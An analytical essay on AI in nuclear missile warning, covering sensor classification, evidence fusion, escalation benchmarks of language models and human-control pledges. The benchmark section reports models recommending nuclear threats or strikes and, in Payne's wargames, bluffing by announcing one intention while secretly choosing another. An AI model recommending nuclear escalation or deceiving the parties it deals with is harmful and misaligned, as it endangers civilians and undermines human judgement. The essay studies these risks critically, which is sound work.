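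Of the false alarms described earlier, a language model would probably have helped most with the Norwegian research rocket of 1995. Norway had announced the launch weeks before, but the notice stayed in another part of the Russian government and never reached the radar crews. A model could have found the notice in seconds and shown it beside the radar track, but only if it had access to correspondence beyond what the radar crews received.

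### Three jobs for AI

AI could classify sensor signals, combine evidence for an officer, or recommend a response. The evidence for each use is very different, though people often discuss them together.

Signal classification is the least controversial use of AI in missile warning. In 2024, according to Agahi, Northrop Grumman was developing software for the US Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to assess whether it is likely to be a missile. Some other proposals would compare a suspicious infrared reading with those of past launches. The American system already compared heat signatures in 1980, so this would improve an existing kind of check rather than add a new one. Others would look for odd patterns that suggest a broken sensor.

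The Pentagon is also looking for software to combine evidence. *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026) describes a "Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine", for which the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit invited bids in September 2026. The software would merge radar, satellite imagery and live video with classified intelligence reports, and produce alerts with a confidence score within five seconds of the data arriving, preferably within two. Bids were still open at the time, so this is only what the Pentagon wants. Peck mainly discusses the software's use in missile defence, where a false alarm is more likely to waste an interceptor than to start a nuclear war.

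Having AI recommend a response is a much bigger step. New Paradigms Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* argues that a president with only a few minutes to decide can't consult many advisers, so a tool that estimated the military effects and civilian deaths of each option might allow a more careful choice than is possible now. That comparison is reasonable, but a tool that helped a president choose between attacks would not show whether the alarm was real.

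### Fewer false alarms and more minutes

AI might be most useful for detecting faults that nobody foresaw. In June 1980, engineers wrote a program to catch one known error, and it missed that error three days later. Software that had learned what NORAD's normal messages looked like might have flagged the stray 2s on their first appearance, without anyone expecting a chip to fail. In 1980 only people could spot an unforeseen fault like this. But a real nuclear attack would be the most unusual thing the system had ever recorded, so software that treated every unusual message as a fault would dismiss it.

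AI could save less time than its speed suggests. In Marsh's timeline, the satellite report and radar confirmation together take between five and nine minutes, and software cannot shorten the wait for a missile to rise above a radar's horizon. NORAD's assessment nominally takes only half a minute, but in practice people were slower. Officers needed nearly six minutes to reject the simulated attack of November 1979, and the June conference ended 32 minutes after the first false display. If software had immediately shown everyone that the sensors were working and had detected nothing, it might have saved several of those minutes.

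The time AI saves reduces the danger only if people use it to check the alarm. In March 2025 General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, told a Senate subcommittee that his command would use AI "to enable and accelerate decision-making", while keeping it subordinate to human authority. If leaders decide sooner instead of checking, they lose the chance to see what the radar shows next.

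### What could mislead the model

Developers have no data on real nuclear attacks with which to train a model. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) identifies the difference between peacetime and crisis data as a key obstacle to making AI safe for nuclear decisions. Classifying signals is least affected by the lack of attack data, because missile tests provide data on real rocket plumes. The problem is greatest for judging politics, because no crisis since 1945 has ended in a nuclear attack, which leaves officers with the same gap in their experience.

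Written reports also often repeat the same information. Suppose a model starts from a 0.1% chance of attack and finds five reports of unusual enemy activity, each three times as likely if an attack is coming as if one isn't. If the reports are independent, their combined likelihood ratio is 3^5, or 243, and the probability of attack rises to about 20%. If all five copy a single source, the ratio is only 3 and the probability is 0.3%. A model that didn't notice the copying would overestimate the probability of attack more than sixtyfold. People make this mistake too, as the Vincennes crew did when several of them relied on one stray signal. Software might be better than people at tracing copies, but only if the reports still name their sources.

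An enemy could also plant false reports. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025), a retired US Air Force general, warns of fabricated recordings of leaders and of tailored disinformation that distorts the signs governments watch for before an attack. The old warning computers could not be misled this way because they took in no news. Officers can be, but a forgery that fools one may not fool another. If four command posts all used the same model, one forgery might mislead them all.

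This risk could be a reason to restrict the model's inputs to authenticated maintenance logs and launch notices. These are harder to fake than news, and they contain the kind of fact that can fully explain a false alarm. The model would then lack most political context, but that seems a small loss because such context has rarely exposed a false alarm.

AI summaries can also mislead officials by sounding confident when they are wrong. In 2026, an analyst's chatbot misidentified the cargo of a Chinese ship, and the report that reached officials looked like any other. People also write overconfident reports, but readers often know which colleagues to doubt. In 2025, Shanahan had recommended requiring anyone who uses generative AI in assessments supporting nuclear options to disclose it.

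The confidence scores that the Pentagon wants would help only if somebody could check them. To test whether a score of 90% is accurate, an engineer has to collect many alerts with that score and count how many were correct. This is possible for ordinary missile launches, but every high score for a nuclear attack so far would have been wrong, so nobody can check whether high scores are accurate for those attacks. An officer's estimate is just as hard to check, but a number on a screen looks more exact.

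Combining evidence can also remove the disagreement that exposes an error. Davidovic imagines an agent that receives a speed of 45 mph from a radar and 38 mph from a camera, works out that both are measuring the same vehicle, and reports one track. Merging the readings is sensible in that case, but the officers of June 1980 recognised the false alarm because their screens showed conflicting information, with 200 missiles in NORAD's message and none in the sensor data. Software built to reconcile its inputs might have removed that conflict. The officers would then have seen a conclusion without the observations behind it, as Petrov did when his screen showed "launch" although the satellite had measured only a flash.

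Davidovic concludes that when an AI agent decides which data to trust and what they mean, human judgement at that stage becomes largely ineffective, even if a person approves the result. I think that goes too far for missile warning, where an officer could still see the raw data on a separate display. The conclusion would be right for any command post that replaced the raw-data display and the agent's display with a single one.

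### More information than people can use

Even accurate information could do harm, Slovic and Lin (2026) write in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, an October article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. They argue that AI can deliver warnings, images and interpretations faster than people can absorb them. In one of their hypothetical examples, an AI correctly detects mobile missile launchers on the move, and a worried official reads the movement as possible preparation for war.

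Slovic and Lin support this with a survey experiment on nearly 3,000 American adults, who read about a winnable ground war with Iran. A nuclear strike on a city could end the war sooner without further American deaths. Support for the strike was 31.6% among participants told it would kill 100,000 civilians and 27.6% among a separate group told it would kill 2 million, so the twentyfold difference in deaths had little effect. When participants later saw both strikes side by side, support for the larger one fell to 5.1%, but support for using one or the other rose to 40%.

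The experiment shows how badly people can weigh accurate casualty figures, and how much the list of options affects their choices, as Weiner also found. It doesn't test overload, because the participants had only a few facts and no AI. Overload is also more plausible in a crisis that lasts for weeks than in the minutes after an alarm. In 1980 the officers didn't have too much information, and they recognised the error by telephoning for more.

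### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have tested what language models recommend in a nuclear crisis. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, August 2026) is the largest of these tests and uses 151 scenarios written by experts in international relations. In half of them, a nuclear-armed state has to decide how far to escalate, with five options that run from no escalation to nuclear use. The rest concern arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The researchers produced 9,514 prompts by changing the country and adding sentences that framed the situation differently. Eight models answered each prompt five times, giving about 380,000 responses.

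The models chose to use nuclear weapons in under 2% of escalation responses, but threatened to use them in 8% to 22%, depending on the model. The answers from all five runs matched on only 43% of escalation prompts. On 24% of the prompts, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

The 43% figure makes the models look more erratic than they are. A model that gave its most common answer 85% of the time would give it in all five runs on only about 44% of prompts (0.85^5). The researchers also ran the models at a fairly high temperature, which makes the output more random. A lower temperature would make the answers more repeatable, but not necessarily better. Gemini, the most consistent model on these prompts, also chose nuclear use most often.

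Choices also varied with the country the model was advising. On average, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31% of responses for North Korea and 10% for the United States. Some of this variation may be appropriate, because countries have different doctrines. In a smaller check, a quarter of the responses for China mentioned its policy of never using nuclear weapons first, so the models draw on political context. Framing had less effect. Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible strategic strike raised the rate for three models by four to eight percentage points.

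The benchmark includes neither correct answers nor human answers for comparison, so it can't show whether officials would be any more consistent. It also doesn't offer the option of asking for more information, as the officers did in 1980.

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reports on 21 simulated nuclear crises in which three models played rival leaders. Each turn, both sides announced an intention and secretly chose an action that could differ from it. The models bluffed, tried to predict each other, and sometimes reduced the violence, but never gave in or withdrew. Claude Sonnet 4 won all its open-ended games against the other models but only a third of those with a deadline, while GPT-5.2 won none of its open-ended games but 75% of those with a deadline. A model tested without time pressure might therefore behave quite differently during a missile alarm.

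Press reports made Payne's results sound worse. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) repeats the claim that the models reached for the nuclear trigger 95% of the time. Payne describes full-scale nuclear attack as rare, so this figure must include smaller steps. It probably also counts games rather than decisions, since 20 of 21 games is 95%.

In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) had nine models advise a nuclear-armed country in the last round of a board game, against an opponent that couldn't retaliate. A launch guaranteed victory, and the prompt mentioned neither civilians nor ethics. Only the language changed between conditions, and each model answered 30 times in each one.

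| Model | Launches when neither side is ahead, English / Japanese | Launches when already winning, English / Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93% / 17% | 40% / 0% |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 100% / 100% | 53% / 13% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% / 93% | 100% / 97% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 83% / 93% | 100% / 87% |

The language the model reasoned in seems to have mattered more than the language of the prompt. When Touchent gave Claude Sonnet an English prompt but told it to reason in Japanese, it launched in 37% of the runs where it was already winning. Adding one sentence that told it to reason in English in its written analysis raised the launch rate to 93%, from 40% with no such instruction. The models that launched almost every time in English also did so in Japanese.

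Elbaum and Panter (2025) are more optimistic in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*. In a simulated crisis with a small model, lowering the model's temperature setting cut the average escalation score by 48%, and telling it to write down ways to calm the situation before acting cut the score by 57%. They conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security are premature. Giving the model a 50-word summary of research on escalation reduced the score by only 8%, so in this case relevant knowledge helped much less than an instruction to look for peaceful options. The results are encouraging, but they also confirm how sensitive these models are to wording, and someone could write an instruction that increased escalation.

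These studies used models that developers have since replaced, so the exact rates may be out of date. They also tested what a model would do in a crisis, and a model that chooses badly in a crisis could still be good at recognising a false alarm.

### What a test of false alarms would need

Payne's games included something close to a false alarm. The program occasionally replaced a player's choice with a more aggressive one, and only that player knew it was an accident, so the opponent had to work out whether the move was deliberate. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that these accidents could only escalate the conflict and happened only once a game had reached the nuclear level, which is a fair criticism of the escalation results. The games also differ from missile warning because the opponent was judging the motive for a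 real move, while a duty officer has to judge whether anything has happened at all.

To test a model properly, researchers would give it the sensor readings, maintenance logs and news available at a particular minute and ask it for the probability of an attack. They would repeat the question as more evidence arrived. Some of the cases would have to be simulated attacks, since the real record contains none.

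Real incidents would make poor test cases unless the researchers disguised them. Any large model has been trained on accounts of the Petrov incident and would recognise a report of five missiles launched from Montana in September 1983. The test should therefore include invented faults, which would also show whether a model can handle a problem nobody has described before.

The results would mean little unless trained officers and a simple program that checks whether the sensors confirm the display were also tested on the same cases. Simple rules could have made most of the successful checks in 1979 and 1980, so a language model would have to do better than those rules to be worth its extra risks.

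The researchers could also change one fact at a time. If they add a radar that reports no attack and is known to miss 5% of attacks, the odds of an attack should fall by a factor of about 20, and they can check the model's answer against that. If they replace calm news with news of an ultimatum, the probability should rise, but nobody knows by how much. The researchers could therefore grade a model's use of cross-checks and system knowledge much better than its use of political context.

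A big advantage of software is that it can be tested on far more alarms than a human crew can. Crews would struggle to judge the tens of thousands of alarms that a realistic test needs, but Jensen and colleagues collected about 380,000 responses from models for one study. Researchers could therefore measure a model's error rate on rare simulated attacks, which has not been done for any human crew. The simulations would still reflect their designers' guesses about an enemy's plans.

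### Promises of human control

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that people will remain in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Their promises differ, according to the Arms Control Association's fact sheet *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, last reviewed in July 2026. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France promised human control over all actions critical to "informing and executing" a decision to use nuclear weapons. The Trump administration repeated the American commitment in similar words in 2026. India's 2026 statement covers only the decisions themselves, while Russia's describes a "decisive role" for human judgement.

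The word "informing" matters for missile warning because an alarm informs the decision. A state that promised human control only over the decision could automate every earlier step without breaking its promise. Even the broader promise, which includes informing the decision, leaves open how much of the checking a person must do. The governments have not agreed on definitions or limits. *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, 2025) found the same lack of clarity.

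In the past, having a human "in the loop" included having someone "verify and analyze the information provided by" the warning and command systems, as well as having someone give the final order, according to a source quoted in the Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"*. Officers did this checking in 1979 and 1980. If AI takes over that work, a president could still make the decision without any person having checked the alarm.

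It's hard to tell how close AI is to filling this role. In September 2025 Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear-armed state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems or formal decision procedures. But he thought AI was bound to spread into the surrounding intelligence and surveillance systems, where leaders might not know it was shaping what they saw. The Pentagon's 2026 request for software that reads intelligence reports and scores missile threats fits that prediction.

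The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants governments to look for such uses systematically. Its September 2026 paper, *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, called on all nuclear-armed states to carry out fail-safe reviews that take account of AI. These reviews are regular, independent examinations of how a country could use nuclear weapons by accident, by mistake or without authority. Earlier reviews could assume that systems mostly behave as designed and that engineers can test them adequately, but the Initiative doubts that either assumption still holds.

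A review could also find where AI would make human checking easier. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, Lin (2025) recommends using AI to strengthen oversight. One way to do this would be to have a model search for innocent explanations of an alarm and show the officer its sources. The review should also establish whether officers at each command post can still see sensor data that no AI has processed, as officers could in June 1980.
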